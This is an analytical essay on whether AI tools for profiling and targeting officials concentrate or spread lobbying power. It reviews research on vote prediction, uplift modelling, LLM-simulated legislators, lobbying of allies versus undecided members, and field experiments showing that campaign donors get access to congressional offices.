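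Power may spread even if small groups do not lobby. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist, proposes AI delegates that would watch politics on each citizen's behalf. Representatives can make deals with special interests partly because voters have no time to check on them, and a delegate could flag a suspicious vote or file a comment on a proposed rule. The essay acknowledges the proposal's weaknesses. In one of its author's experiments, AI gave sensible advice on shareholder votes, but small changes in a proposal's wording easily reversed the advice. A lobbyist drafting an obscure amendment could exploit the same flaw. AI companies also control the systems that delegates would run on, which creates a conflict of interest when a citizen wants to complain about an AI company.

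*AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, an extract from Schneier and Sanders's book published by AI Frontiers, suggests that AI assistants could make ballot initiatives, in which citizens vote directly on policies, a more effective way to make law. Profiles of legislators would matter less if legislators made fewer of the decisions.

People who sell these tools tend to favour the view that the tools spread power. Y Combinator's *Locke* introduces a lobbying firm, founded in 2026, that combines AI agents with human lobbyists and serves early-stage companies. Locke wants a future in which government support depends on "what you make, not who you know." But it employs in-house lobbyists to take clients from research to a first meeting, and its founder used to work at the White House, so for now connections still seem to be part of what it sells. On the blog of VoterVoice, which sells advocacy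 software, Brian Rubenstein, a consultant to nonprofit organisations, promises small teams a big impact but adds that people still have to supply the political intelligence and the relationships.

These claims may be true, but the companies have a commercial reason to talk about price and say less about who gets a meeting. If Locke succeeds, the newcomers who benefit will be start-ups, which will gain influence relative to established companies. Business already accounts for most federal lobbying money, so this could spread power among companies without helping tenants or patients.

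Nay, who ran the early test of a language model as a corporate lobbyist, thought cheaper lobbying might help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations, and so "democratize" some aspects of influence. But he added that campaign donations arguably matter more than any of the writing tasks he tested.

### AI targeting changes little

The sceptical view accepts that the software works, at least as a research tool, and questions whether research is what lobbyists lack.

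1. Officials decide mainly according to their own convictions, their party, their voters and the advice of people they trust.
2. Good lobbyists already know which officials are wavering and who can get through to them.
3. AI tools add little to that knowledge, and cannot supply trust, allies or a party leader's consent.
4. Groups without good lobbyists may learn whom to approach, but this alone will not get them a serious hearing.

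Therefore, the tools make lobbying cheaper to prepare but change few decisions.

A member of Congress may privately like an amendment that her party's leaders have told everyone to oppose. Even if a profile correctly records her sympathy and an AI system writes her an excellent letter, she will probably still vote no. The leaders are the ones who could free her to vote yes, and Washington lobbyists know who they are.

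Research in political science gives this view a good deal of support. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbying mostly as help for allies, and lobbyists don't need a prediction model to find their allies. In the theory that Hirsch, Kang and colleagues tested, a lobbyist's word is valuable because she turns some clients away to protect her reputation. Software that writes a persuasive letter for any paying client has no such reputation to lose. Lobbyists who once worked for a senator lose revenue when that senator leaves office, though they presumably know as much about policy as before.

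However, these researchers were mostly not writing about AI. Hall and Deardorff published their theory in 2006, and Groll and McKinley described lobbyists' spreadsheets in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Their findings concern human lobbyists who had to do their own research. Applying them to AI assumes that trust and alliances will matter as much when research costs almost nothing, which is a reasonable guess that the studies did not test.

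Some sceptics do address AI directly. A review of *Rewiring Democracy* points out that passing a contentious law involves more than managing information. Legislators negotiate compromises, and sometimes leave a provision vague on purpose so that the courts can settle it later. The review concludes that AI's role in lawmaking may be more limited than Schneier and Sanders, who wrote the book, suggest. They themselves observe that the internet barely reduced the advantage that wealth gives to political candidates. This is evidence against the hope that new technology spreads power, but it fits the concentration view at least as well as the sceptical one.

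Schneier and Sanders agree that AI cannot supply access, and conclude that people who already have access will gain. Sceptics would reply that a lobbyist with good access already knows how to use it. This reply is most plausible in Congress, where a lobbyist can get to know many of the 535 members over a career. It is less plausible for a firm working in dozens of state legislatures, or on a new issue where nobody has taken a position.

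### Five questions that divide the views

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions of fact. The table gives the answer that would support each view.

| Question | Power concentrates if | Power spreads if | Little changes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction: can software tell which officials are persuadable? | It does so about as well as experts, in far more places | It does so well enough to replace an expert whom small groups can't afford | It adds little to what lobbyists know |
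| Choice of target: whom does it pay to approach? | Officials who are hard to identify without analysis | Officials whom outsiders could reach if they knew whom to ask | Known allies and leaders |
| Effect of access: does a hearing change what officials do? | Yes, and money buys more hearings | Yes, and small groups can get hearings too | Rarely, because positions and party loyalties are firm |
| Effect of tailoring: do messages written for one official work better? | Yes, and large lobbies can deliver more of them | Yes, and software writes them as well as a professional | No, because the messenger matters more |
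| Distribution: who gets the tools, and who gains most from them? | Wealthy groups get better tools, or more out of the same ones | Small groups get similar tools and gain more from them | Whoever gets them gains little, or rivals' gains cancel out |

An unfavourable answer in one row does not necessarily rule out a view. Suppose a model could identify exactly which aide was open to a tenants' association's case. If that aide never met with strangers, the association would be no better off, and the sceptics could still be right. A tool that a veteran lobbyist would find crude could help an association that currently writes to everyone. And a client could benefit from an amendment that nobody noticed even if tailored messages turned out to be useless.

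The distribution question covers both who can afford the tools and how the tools change existing differences in power. At an event described in the Ash Center's *AI on the Ballot*, Schneier asked people who sell political AI whether they were making politics more democratic or increasing those differences. A low price would not be enough to show that they were making it more democratic, because the gap between the company and the charity in the earlier example doubled even though both got their software for free.

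## Can a model tell which officials are persuadable?

Language models can predict most legislators' votes from little more than a name and a party, but nobody appears to have shown that a model can predict which legislators a lobbyist could persuade. Researchers can check a predicted vote against the roll call, but they can't directly check a prediction of how lobbying would change that vote, because nobody can observe the same legislator both lobbied and left alone. Election campaigns have the same problem with voters and have partly solved it by running experiments.

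### How campaigns estimate uplift

*Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes three scores that American campaigns calculate for each voter. A behaviour score estimates the chance that the voter will do something, such as turn out or donate. A support score estimates the chance that the voter prefers the campaign's candidate. A responsiveness score estimates uplift, which is how a call, letter or visit would change what the voter does.

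A support score of 50 means that half of the voters with that score would back the candidate. All of them may have firm views that the campaign can't see, so the score doesn't show that a voter is undecided.

Campaigns calculate responsiveness scores in four steps:

1. They take a large sample of voters and contact a randomly chosen part of it.
2. Pollsters then ask everyone in the sample whom they support.
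3. Analysts compare the answers of people who were and weren't contacted, and fit a model of which kinds of voter the contact changed most.
4. The model scores all the other voters, and the campaign contacts the responsive ones and avoids those likely to react badly.

The method depends on choosing at random which voters get a call. Those who aren't called then show roughly what the others would have done without a call. Comparing the two groups gives the average uplift for voters of a certain kind, but not the uplift for any single voter.

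Such experiments can be very large. In 2006, researchers in Michigan sent some registered voters a letter threatening to tell their neighbours whether they had voted. *Denoised IPW-Lasso for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation in Randomized Experiments* (2025) reanalyses data on 38,201 people who were sent this letter and 191,243 in the comparison group. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average. An earlier reanalysis, *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017), found the largest average effect among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections. A model of turnout would have ranked people by how likely they were to vote, but it would not have shown that the letter worked best on those in the middle of the ranking.

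Even with experimental data, ordinary prediction methods can miss uplift, the change that contact causes. One method is to fit separate models to the people who were contacted and those who weren't, then subtract one prediction from the other. According to *Uplift Modeling with Multiple Treatments and General Response Types* (2017), the result often reflects who was likely to act anyway instead of whom the contact changed. The problem gets worse when data are scarce or noisy, or when uplift is small. Another method is to fit a single model to everyone and treat contact as one more input. *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modeling and uplift modeling* (2020) describes a test of this method on data from an experiment in which canvassers talked to people about prejudice against transgender people. The model estimated an effect of about zero for nearly everyone, although the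 average effect was 0.22 on the study's scale.

Campaign contact in general elections persuades almost nobody on average, but early experiments can sometimes identify voters who are persuadable. One labour group used such experiments to choose whom to canvass. Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* that, in one state, this gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition.

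### Why lobbyists can't simply copy the method

A legislature has too few members for an experiment like Michigan's. Suppose a lobby visited a random half of the 435 members of the House before a close vote. The margin of error on the average uplift would be roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of members visited and left alone, and p is the share who vote yes. With p at one half, the margin is about 9 percentage points either way. The same formula gives about half a point for the Michigan letter. Testing whether House members in competitive seats respond more than those in safe ones would require the lobby to compare two smaller groups, which would raise the margin from 9 points to about 19. Adjusting for each member's party would narrow the House margins, because party explains so many votes, but differences between individual members would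 still be hard to detect.

Lobbyists could combine data from many bills, but a member who is open to argument about farm subsidies may be immovable on abortion. Legislators also talk to each other. If a visit persuades one member and she persuades a colleague whom nobody visited, comparing visited members with unvisited ones will understate the visit's effect. Researchers studying turnout have a partial remedy. The survey of uplift modelling describes an analysis that used only the single-voter households from a 1998 experiment, so that people who got a visit could not influence another voter in the same household. This remedy isn't available for legislators, because they all have colleagues.

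Historical records are a poor substitute for an experiment because lobbyists choose whom to meet. Suppose a firm met 40 of 100 legislators about a bill, and 32 of those 40 (80 percent) voted yes, compared with 15 of the 60 it didn't meet (25 percent). A model trained on these records might estimate that a meeting raises support by 55 percentage points. But if the firm mostly met its allies, and 30 of the 40 were going to vote yes anyway, the meetings changed two votes and raised support among those 40 by only 5 points. If the firm instead spent its time on the legislators least likely to vote yes, its meetings might seem to reduce support.

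Analysts can remove some of this bias by comparing legislators with similar parties, districts and voting records. They can't adjust for facts missing from the records, such as an aide's private hint that the legislator was starting to change their mind. Legislators also hear from staff, constituents, the media and colleagues, and Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* notes that this makes the effect of any one piece of information very hard to isolate.

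Few legislatures systematically collect and publish what organisations lobbied for on each bill, according to *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022). The study used Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where the records show which side an organisation took on a proposal. A model of uplift would also need data on which legislators the organisation's lobbyists spoke to.

Researchers can run randomised experiments on lobbying, at least on a small scale. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Without a detectable average effect, researchers have little chance of modelling which legislators respond most.

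Lobbyists do have one advantage over campaigns, because legislators' recorded votes are public and lobbyists can see the outcome without polling. A firm that sent thousands of briefings to legislators in many states, and left out a random few each time, could gradually collect useful data. But clients might object to leaving out possible supporters, and data from emailed briefings may be little help in predicting the effect of meetings. Only a firm with a lot of business could run such a programme, so if it worked, it would probably favour the largest lobbies.

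### Votes are easier to predict

Researchers have had more success in predicting votes. Li, Gong and Jiang (2025), in *Political Actor Agent*, built an early system in which language models play individual legislators, in this case 432 members of the US House. Each member's profile contained personal details, facts about the district, a record of sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model assessed each bill against the member's own judgement, the voters' wishes and the party leadership's line. Simulated party leaders, the chair of the relevant committee and members of related caucuses voted first, and everyone else saw their votes before deciding.

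The system predicted about 92 percent of votes correctly with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. It narrowly beat the best older method when that method had plenty of training data, and beat it by a wider margin when data were scarce. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate it would be to always guess the more common vote, so it is hard to tell how impressive 92 percent is. When they removed the stage in which leaders vote first, accuracy fell to about 81 percent. Removing the facts about the district, which lobbying software relies on heavily, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

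*Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) provides a baseline. The researchers tested language models on 27,770 decisions by 710 members in 47 important votes in 2024. The best results came from a version of Meta's Llama 3, which received each member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European political group. To describe each proposal, the researchers supplied speeches by the groups' representatives, in random order and without names or parties. The model then wrote out its reasoning and chose to vote for, vote against or abstain.

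About 77 percent of the real votes were in favour, so a program that always predicted "for" would be right 77 percent of the time. Kreutner and colleagues therefore used F1, a measure that combines precision and recall for each type of vote. For votes against, precision is the share of the model's "against" predictions that were correct, and recall is the share of real votes against that the model correctly predicted.

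F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three types of vote, each weighted by its share of the real votes. Always answering "for" gives a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 1 on votes in favour, for an F1 of 0.87. It scores zero on the other two types, which lowers the weighted F1 to 0.666. The model reached 0.793, which is clearly better, but this doesn't mean that 79.3 percent of its predictions were right.

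The model almost never predicted an abstention, although about 6 percent of the real votes were abstentions. Models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, predicted more of them, but at best only 13 percent of those predictions were correct. Failing to predict abstentions does not necessarily mean a tool would fail to find undecided members, because members often abstain for strategic reasons and may have made up their minds long before the vote. Most of the abstentions came from groups that were in opposition on most proposals.

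Votes against the party line are probably a better sign of independence, and the model had trouble predicting these too. Its predictions depended heavily on party. In a test with a smaller version of Llama, the name alone gave an F1 of 0.681, the name and national party gave 0.722, and all the attributes together gave 0.728. Adding party accounted for nearly 90 percent of the improvement over the name alone. For the centre-left and progressive groups, the main model usually got the group's majority position right, so most of its mistakes came from members who broke with their group, the same members a lobbyist looking for waverers would want to find.

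A longer record might reveal more about individuals. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated 138 Swiss legislators using votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023. Each simulation starts from the legislator's recorded vote and explains it using their past record, so it doesn't predict votes. Gudiño-Rosero wanted to see whether the simulations could write a joint statement that reflected the range of views within a party better than the party's own press releases.

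He also checked the simulations' accuracy by having them rate how well each press release represented the legislator, then comparing these ratings with ones that a language model produced from the same legislator's later speeches on the same issue. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, the correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats and 0.54 for the Greens, but only 0.25 for The Centre and 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. For some parties, twenty years of records were a weak guide to what members would say next. Gudiño-Rosero created "digital twins" of parties instead of individual politicians partly because someone could use a politician's twin to manipulate that politician, but each party's twin is still made up of simulated individuals.

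The models that played legislators in these studies are now old, and current ones would probably predict votes better.

### Lobbying simulated legislators

In a simulation, researchers can hold the same vote with and without lobbying, which is impossible in a real parliament. The difference between a simulated legislator's two votes is that legislator's uplift. If simulated legislators responded like real ones, lobbyists could test every argument on them before calling the real ones.

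In a similar test, Kreutner and colleagues had a language model rewrite the speeches about each proposal to argue the opposite side, using only information from the originals. Human volunteers checked one speech per proposal and judged that 43 of the 47 had changed sides. With the reversed speeches, the weighted F1 fell from 0.772 to 0.753. Both figures are for a version of the test in which the model predicted votes without writing out its reasoning. Most predictions evidently depended more on who the member was than on what the speeches argued.

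The simulated members who changed their votes most came from the far left and the far right, while centrists barely moved. This more likely reflects the models' limitations than the real members' openness to persuasion. Without a role to play, the models tended to vote like the Parliament's centre-left and liberal groups. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that the models are poor at maintaining views far from this default, so new arguments easily change their votes. If so, a lobbyist who used the results to find persuadable members would instead find those the models imitate badly. The researchers did not test whether the real members were open to the same arguments.

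In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) also simulated the lobbying. Language models played legislators in seven countries, who considered 100 fictional bills. For each bill, one interest group represented the industries that would gain and another those that would lose. Each group saw the bill's true effect on every member's district and the position of the member's party, and could choose up to 12 members to brief. It then gave each of them a short message and a figure for the effect on their district, which could be false. Onami and colleagues limited the number of briefings to observe whether groups approached allies, neutral members or opponents, but they don't report whom the groups chose.

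When Alibaba's Qwen3-14B played the legislators, about 90 percent of those briefed by groups that stood to gain from the bill voted for it, compared with about 30 percent of those briefed by groups that stood to lose. The groups chose whom to brief and may have chosen members who already agreed with them, so this gap doesn't measure how much the briefings changed votes. But selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3-14B's votes mostly followed the briefings and barely reflected the members' own interests.

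Onami and colleagues also ran the simulation with parts removed. Removing the briefings changed whether 16 percent of bills became law, averaged across four models. Also removing campaign contributions raised this to 17 percent, and removing party discipline changed 29 percent. However, language models can give different answers to the same question, and the paper doesn't report how many outcomes change when the full simulation is rerun. If that figure were 10 percent, the briefings would account for much less than 16 percent.

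These results are weak evidence about real legislators, partly because they depend heavily on which model plays the legislators. Members with a district were instructed to put it ahead of their party. When the two conflicted, legislators played by Qwen3-14B followed the district 6 percent of the time and those played by Google's Gemma-4-12B did so 54 percent of the time, so at most one model could be a good guide to the same parliament. A simulated legislator also has no career to protect and no years of dealings with a lobbyist who might be lying. To show that such a simulation can find persuadable officials, researchers would need to compare its predictions with the results of randomised lobbying of real officials.

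A model may not need any of this data. Experienced lobbyists judge who is persuadable without running experiments, and a capable language model could reason similarly from speeches, district news and notes of past meetings. Its judgments might be good, but a convincing explanation for them wouldn't prove that they were. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models to explain the reasons behind 15 Romanian bills. On average, the best three scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the official explanations. All six did well on routine bills, such as those putting European Union rules into national law, but invented plausible reasons for bills with unusual political origins. A model could also invent a plausible reason to think a senator is persuadable.

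### When an inaccurate model is worth having

A model can make many mistakes and still save a lobbyist time. Suppose that a visit would win the support of 10 out of 100 officials, and that a model identifies these movable officials with 80 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. Sensitivity is the share of movable officials whom the model flags, so it flags 8 of the 10. Specificity is the share of immovable officials whom it correctly leaves out, so it leaves out 72 of the other 90 and flags 18 by mistake. The lobbyist then has 26 officials to visit instead of 100, though only 8 of the 26 are movable.

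Although 69 percent of the 26 names on the list are wrong, a lobbyist who visited them all would meet 8 movable officials, about three times the 2.6 they would meet on average by visiting 26 officials at random. Whether that matters depends on what a visit costs. If each visit costs $1,000 and winning over an official is worth $5,000, visiting all 100 officials would lose $50,000, while visiting the 26 on the list would make $14,000.

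| Value of a movable official, relative to the cost of a visit | Best plan without the model | Best plan with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3.25 times | Visit nobody | Visit nobody |
| 3.25 to 10 times | Visit nobody | Visit the 26 on the list |
| 10 to 37 times | Visit everyone | Visit the 26 on the list |
| More than 37 times | Visit everyone | Visit everyone |

The last threshold comes from the 74 officials the model leaves out. Two of them are movable, so a lobbyist who visited all 74 would make an average of 37 visits for each movable official. Visiting them all makes sense only if one official's support is worth at least 37 visits.

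The model is therefore most useful for expensive contacts such as meetings, which a lobbyist can arrange only in limited numbers. An email costs almost nothing, so a lobbyist could ignore the list and email all 100 officials, unless unwanted messages would annoy them. Cheap AI-written letters may likewise make it less important to choose the right recipients.

The list also gets worse when few officials are movable. If party leaders have settled nearly every vote and only 2 of the 100 officials are still movable, the same model flags about 21, and fewer than 2 of those are movable. If 30 are movable, it flags 38, and 24 of those are movable.

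The 80 percent figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured either one for a tool that profiles officials. If both were 50 percent, the model would flag 50 officials, of whom 5 were persuadable, which is no better than choosing at random. A buyer couldn't tell from the list whether the model's figures were 80 percent or 50 percent.

Even a model that really reached 80 percent would be little help to a veteran lobbyist who could already name 15 officials and be right about 8.

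## Are undecided officials the best targets?

Lobbying software often directs users to "swing" lawmakers, on the assumption that lobbying has the most effect on people who haven't made up their minds. Research only partly supports this assumption. Lobbyists spend much of their time with officials who already agree with them, and political scientists have debated the reasons for decades. If helping allies is usually the better use of a lobbyist's time, even a perfect list of undecided officials would omit many of the people worth lobbying.

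### Winning over the undecided

The case for approaching undecided officials is that only members near the middle can change the result of a vote, since firm supporters and firm opponents will vote the same way whatever a lobbyist does. If lobbyists buy votes with campaign contributions, the votes of slightly opposed members cost least. If they persuade with information, such as a poll of voters at home, it matters most to unsure members. Lobbyists might also visit some wavering allies, but only to keep the other side from winning them over.

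Hall and Deardorff point out that these theories fit the evidence poorly. Most contributions go to members who already agree with the donor. One study they cite estimated that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by giving only $180 more, so little that it is hard to believe members were selling their votes. The persuasion theory has a different problem, because an undecided member already hears from party whips, colleagues, White House staff and constituents, and one more lobbyist may tell her little that is new.

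Hall and Deardorff still expect lobbyists to pursue undecided members when the member has a weak preference on the issue, a public vote is likely to settle it, and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is fairly uncommon, because much of the work on a bill happens in committee or behind the scenes. It occurs most often before major votes, which also get the most news coverage, and this may be why people associate lobbying with swing votes.

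### Helping allies do more

Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbying is mostly a subsidy to allies depends on legislators having more goals than time. A legislator who cares about both clean air and crop prices has to divide her staff between them. A lobbyist may be unable to make her care more about clean air, but can reduce the staff time she needs to make progress on it by doing some of the work.

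Some of this help ends up supporting work on other issues. If a lobbyist writes a speech on clean air that the member was going to give anyway, her staff have a free afternoon and may spend most of it on crop prices. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying more often works like a matching grant, which requires the recipient to contribute too. If a lobbyist suggests an amendment, for example, the member has to assign an aide to develop it. Her office then does more on clean air and less on something else.

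Under this theory, the best targets are the strongest allies, because they divert the least help to other causes. The theory also favours the most effective members, such as committee leaders with expert staff and control of the agenda. Undecided members are poor targets because they may never use the help, and opponents are worse.

Allies can also be useful when there is no vote, as in the challenges to agencies that Hall and Miler studied. *Seeking friends and influencers* (Alemán and Dockendorff, 2024) describes how, in April 2018, a group representing small and medium fishing companies in Chile asked a deputy to join them at a meeting with the undersecretary of fisheries. A list of swing votes would not have helped the group choose that deputy.

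### Using allies as messengers

Allies can also persuade colleagues who would distrust the lobbyist. Alemán and Dockendorff summarise a model, published by Awad in 2020, in which an interest group gives information to an ally, who passes it on to doubtful legislators. In the model, moderate allies do this better than extreme ones.

*Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) models how useful each legislator would be to an interest group as a messenger to her colleagues. The group wants a reform and knows its quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Each legislator supports the reform only if its quality reaches her own threshold, so legislators with low thresholds are closer to the group. The group can hide evidence but can't fake it. It can show its evidence to everyone, or privately to one legislator who then tells her colleagues whether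 she endorses the reform.

Suppose the median legislator, whose vote decides the outcome, has a threshold of 0.7. If the group shows everyone its evidence, the reform passes only when its quality is at least 0.7, which has a 30 percent chance of happening. If the group instead shows the evidence to an ally with threshold c, colleagues can infer from her endorsement only that the quality is between c and 1.

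average quality after an endorsement = (1 + c) ÷ 2

The median legislator follows the endorsement if this average is at least 0.7. The table compares three allies, assuming the committee chair will allow a vote.

| Ally's threshold | Average quality after her endorsement | Chance that the reform passes | Gain over showing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 40% | 10 points |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 60% | 30 points |
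| 0.3 | 0.65 | 30% | None |

The ally at 0.4 is worth three times as much to the group as the ally at 0.6, because she endorses more reforms and the median legislator still believes her. The ally at 0.3 is even closer to the group, but she would endorse so many mediocre reforms that her endorsement would no longer convince the median legislator. The group gains nothing by going through her instead of showing everyone its evidence.

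The chair's position can change all of these values. She expects the reforms that a majority would pass on the evidence to have an average quality of 0.85. If her threshold is 0.8, she allows a vote, and private access to her adds nothing. If her threshold is 0.9, she blocks the vote, and no other legislator can help the group. The reform can then pass only if the group shows her evidence that its quality is at least 0.9, which gives it a 10 percent chance. Access to the chair is therefore more valuable to the group when she is more hostile.

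Two legislators with identical views can differ greatly in their value to a lobbyist, depending on what their colleagues think. Awad and Minaudier say the model suits technical questions, such as how to regulate complex financial products, better than issues such as abortion, where ideology matters more than expertise. The model also treats allies as useful only for the information they pass on or act on, which leaves out other contributions. For example, an ally who convinces nobody might still draft a useful amendment with a lobbyist's help.

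### Whom lobbyists approach

American disclosure reports don't name the members of Congress whom lobbyists contacted, but Chile has required officials to record their meetings with lobbyists since 2014. Alemán and Dockendorff analysed 5,129 meetings that members of the Chamber of Deputies held with businesses, unions and professional groups between 2014 and 2022. They placed deputies on a left-right scale based on their votes, and treated the right as the natural ally of business and the left as the natural ally of labour.

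Big business and unions both met mostly with their allies. Over a four-year term, the model predicted about 4.5 meetings with big business for a typical right-wing deputy and 2.5 for a typical left-wing one. For unions, it predicted 4.2 meetings for the right-wing deputy and 6.7 for the left-wing one. Moderates had no more meetings than deputies with more extreme views, and moderate allies had fewer than other allies. These results fit the subsidy theory and go against Awad's prediction that groups prefer moderate messengers.

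Lobbyists also tended to meet more with influential deputies. Sitting on the finance committee raised the predicted number of meetings with each type of group from 4.4 to 5.7. Alemán and Dockendorff also measured how closely deputies were connected through bills they had written together. Well-connected deputies had about 5.6 predicted meetings, compared with 3.5 for poorly connected ones. Lobbyists may have wanted well-connected deputies to pass their message to colleagues, but such deputies may also be better at passing bills themselves.

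Groups approached some of their opponents, contrary to what the subsidy theory would suggest. Alemán and Dockendorff identified 23 meetings about a pension reform that the president proposed in 2018. Fifteen were with businesses, which supported the reform. Two-thirds of the deputies whom businesses approached belonged to right-wing parties. The left-wing deputies they approached sat on the finance or labour committees, which handled the reform.

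The study is good evidence that lobbyists in Chile don't seek out centrists, but it doesn't show that they neglect undecided deputies. The scale measures general ideology, and a deputy on the far left may be undecided about a fishing bill. A bill or law was mentioned in only about 20 percent of business meetings and 29 percent of union meetings, so many may have had nothing to do with a vote.

Lobbyists give a different picture when researchers ask them directly. In a conjoint experiment, *On Whose Door to Knock?* (Miller, 2022) asked federal lobbyists and policy advocates to choose which of several invented members they would approach to advance a proposal. The members' features varied at random, which showed how much each feature affected the choice. Respondents favoured members who were undecided or weakly supportive and whose role gave them influence at the proposal's current stage. In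 Chile itself, lobbyists and interest groups surveyed for *Strategies, access and influence* (2024) said that trying to persuade undecided legislators was more effective than trying to persuade allies or opponents.

The Chilean survey and the meeting records can both be accurate. Lobbyists may think that undecided legislators are the best people to persuade, yet spend most of their meetings on other work, such as planning an amendment with an ally. They may also describe an ideal strategy that they can't follow because undecided legislators won't meet them. The survey in *All of the Above* (Newmark and Nownes, 2023) suggests that lobbyists target allied, undecided and opposing lawmakers, both in committee and on the floor.

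Serlin and You (2025), in *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, get around the gap in American records by following lobbyists' campaign donations. Groups have to report which lobbyists they hire on each issue, and lobbyists have to report which members they give to. Serlin and You multiply the two and add up the results for all of a group's lobbyists:

connections between a group and a member = sum over lobbyists of (reports naming the lobbyist × the lobbyist's donations to the member)

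In 2013, for example, ExxonMobil reported hiring a lobbyist on environmental matters who donated to Senator Tim Kaine that year, so Serlin and You count a connection between ExxonMobil and Kaine on the environment. They then compared groups' positions with opinion in members' districts. Members from more conservative districts had connections with more conservative groups, and in over 70 percent of lobbying, the group and the member's district were fairly close ideologically. Serlin and You see this as evidence against vote buying, since a group has little reason to pay a member whose voters already want what it wants. The pattern fits both subsidies and persuasion, so it doesn't show whether allies or undecided members matter more.

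The method could also produce some of this pattern by itself, because a lobbyist who gives money to friends but mostly calls undecided members would appear to lobby only friends. Serlin and You found that their measure correlates strongly with groups lobbying on bills the member sponsored, which is somewhat reassuring but doesn't show whom the lobbyists called.

### Would better information change the choice?

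Records of lobbyists' contacts may not show which officials are most worth approaching. As Awad and Minaudier note, the most valuable official may refuse to meet, and researchers then see only the connections that officials allowed. Lobbyists can also misjudge whom to approach. In Chile, female officials had about a fifth fewer meetings with lobbyists than men with similar ideology, committee seats and connections. The women may have been less useful to lobbyists for some reason the study didn't measure, or lobbyists may have underestimated them. In either case, software that learned from past contacts would reproduce the gap.

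Hall and Deardorff give uncertainty as one of the main reasons for avoiding undecided members. A lobbyist can't be sure that such a member will use the help for the lobbyist's cause, so software that reduced this uncertainty could make some of them better targets than allies. Suppose a lobbyist has time to prepare one detailed briefing. An ally would certainly use it, raising a bill's chance of passing by 3 percentage points. An undecided member would raise it by 6 points if she came to support the bill, and by nothing otherwise. If 40 percent of undecided members would come to support the bill, briefing one at random would add 2.4 points on average, so the ally is the better choice. If software could pick out undecided members of whom 70 percent would support it, briefing one of those would add 4.2 points on average. Briefing a member the software picked would be better than briefing the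 ally only if more than half of its picks would come to support the bill.

### What a map of officials would need

A ranking of legislators from "for" to "against", with the undecided in the middle, covers only one of the reasons to approach someone.

| Purpose of the approach | What the lobbyist needs to know |
|---|---|
| Win a vote | The official's position on this bill, how firm it is, and how close the vote will be |
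| Get an ally to do more | What she would do without help, how busy her staff are, and what powers she has |
| Persuade others through an ally | Which colleagues trust her on this issue, and where the deciding votes are |
| Get a vote scheduled | Who controls the agenda, and what they expect a majority to do |

Software can use public records to map who writes bills with whom, as Alemán and Dockendorff did, and update the map for every legislature where a firm works. But writing bills together is only a rough sign of trust, and two members who cooperate on roads may ignore each other on health. Allies can also supply information that no database has. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists who identify wavering members and their concerns, then pass this information to friendly members, who do the persuading. A wavering member may therefore be the target without appearing in the lobbyist's contact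 records.

Even a rough map of legislators' connections could help small groups. The median company in the Chilean records met with a deputy just once in a four-year term, so choosing a better-connected ally might improve its whole campaign. Established lobbyists would still be better at judging what an ally would do with their help. Hall and Deardorff presume that only a lobbyist with a close, recurring relationship with a member could estimate how readily she would drop other work for the lobbyist's issue. A firm with years of meeting notes could give software some of that knowledge, while a newcomer would have only the public record.

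## Does access change what officials do?

Choosing the right official helps a lobbyist only if that official agrees to hear the case and then acts differently because of it. Evidence that money buys meetings does not show that it buys decisions, though people often treat it that way. A donor may easily meet a senator without changing what the senator does, and a group with a convincing case may never get an appointment. Researchers have tested both steps with field experiments, which randomly assign contacts in real political settings and compare the results.

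### Who gets a meeting

Members of Congress give lobbyists little of their own time. In the late 1970s, a House commission found that the average representative spent 1.1 percent of the working week with interest groups (Liu 2022, *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*). In a 70-hour week, that would be about 46 minutes.

Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* tested whether donors get more of this time. In the summer of 2013, the liberal organisation CREDO Action was campaigning for a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 House districts, it found about a dozen of its members who had given money to political campaigns and were willing to meet their representative's office. All 191 representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three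 similar ones. In each group, one office chosen at random got an email describing the visitors as local campaign donors, and the other two got the same email describing them as local constituents.

| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
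| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office granted a meeting, but a large effect on who attended. Of 64 offices, 8 offered donors a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with 3 of 127 for constituents. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, though the number of such meetings is small.

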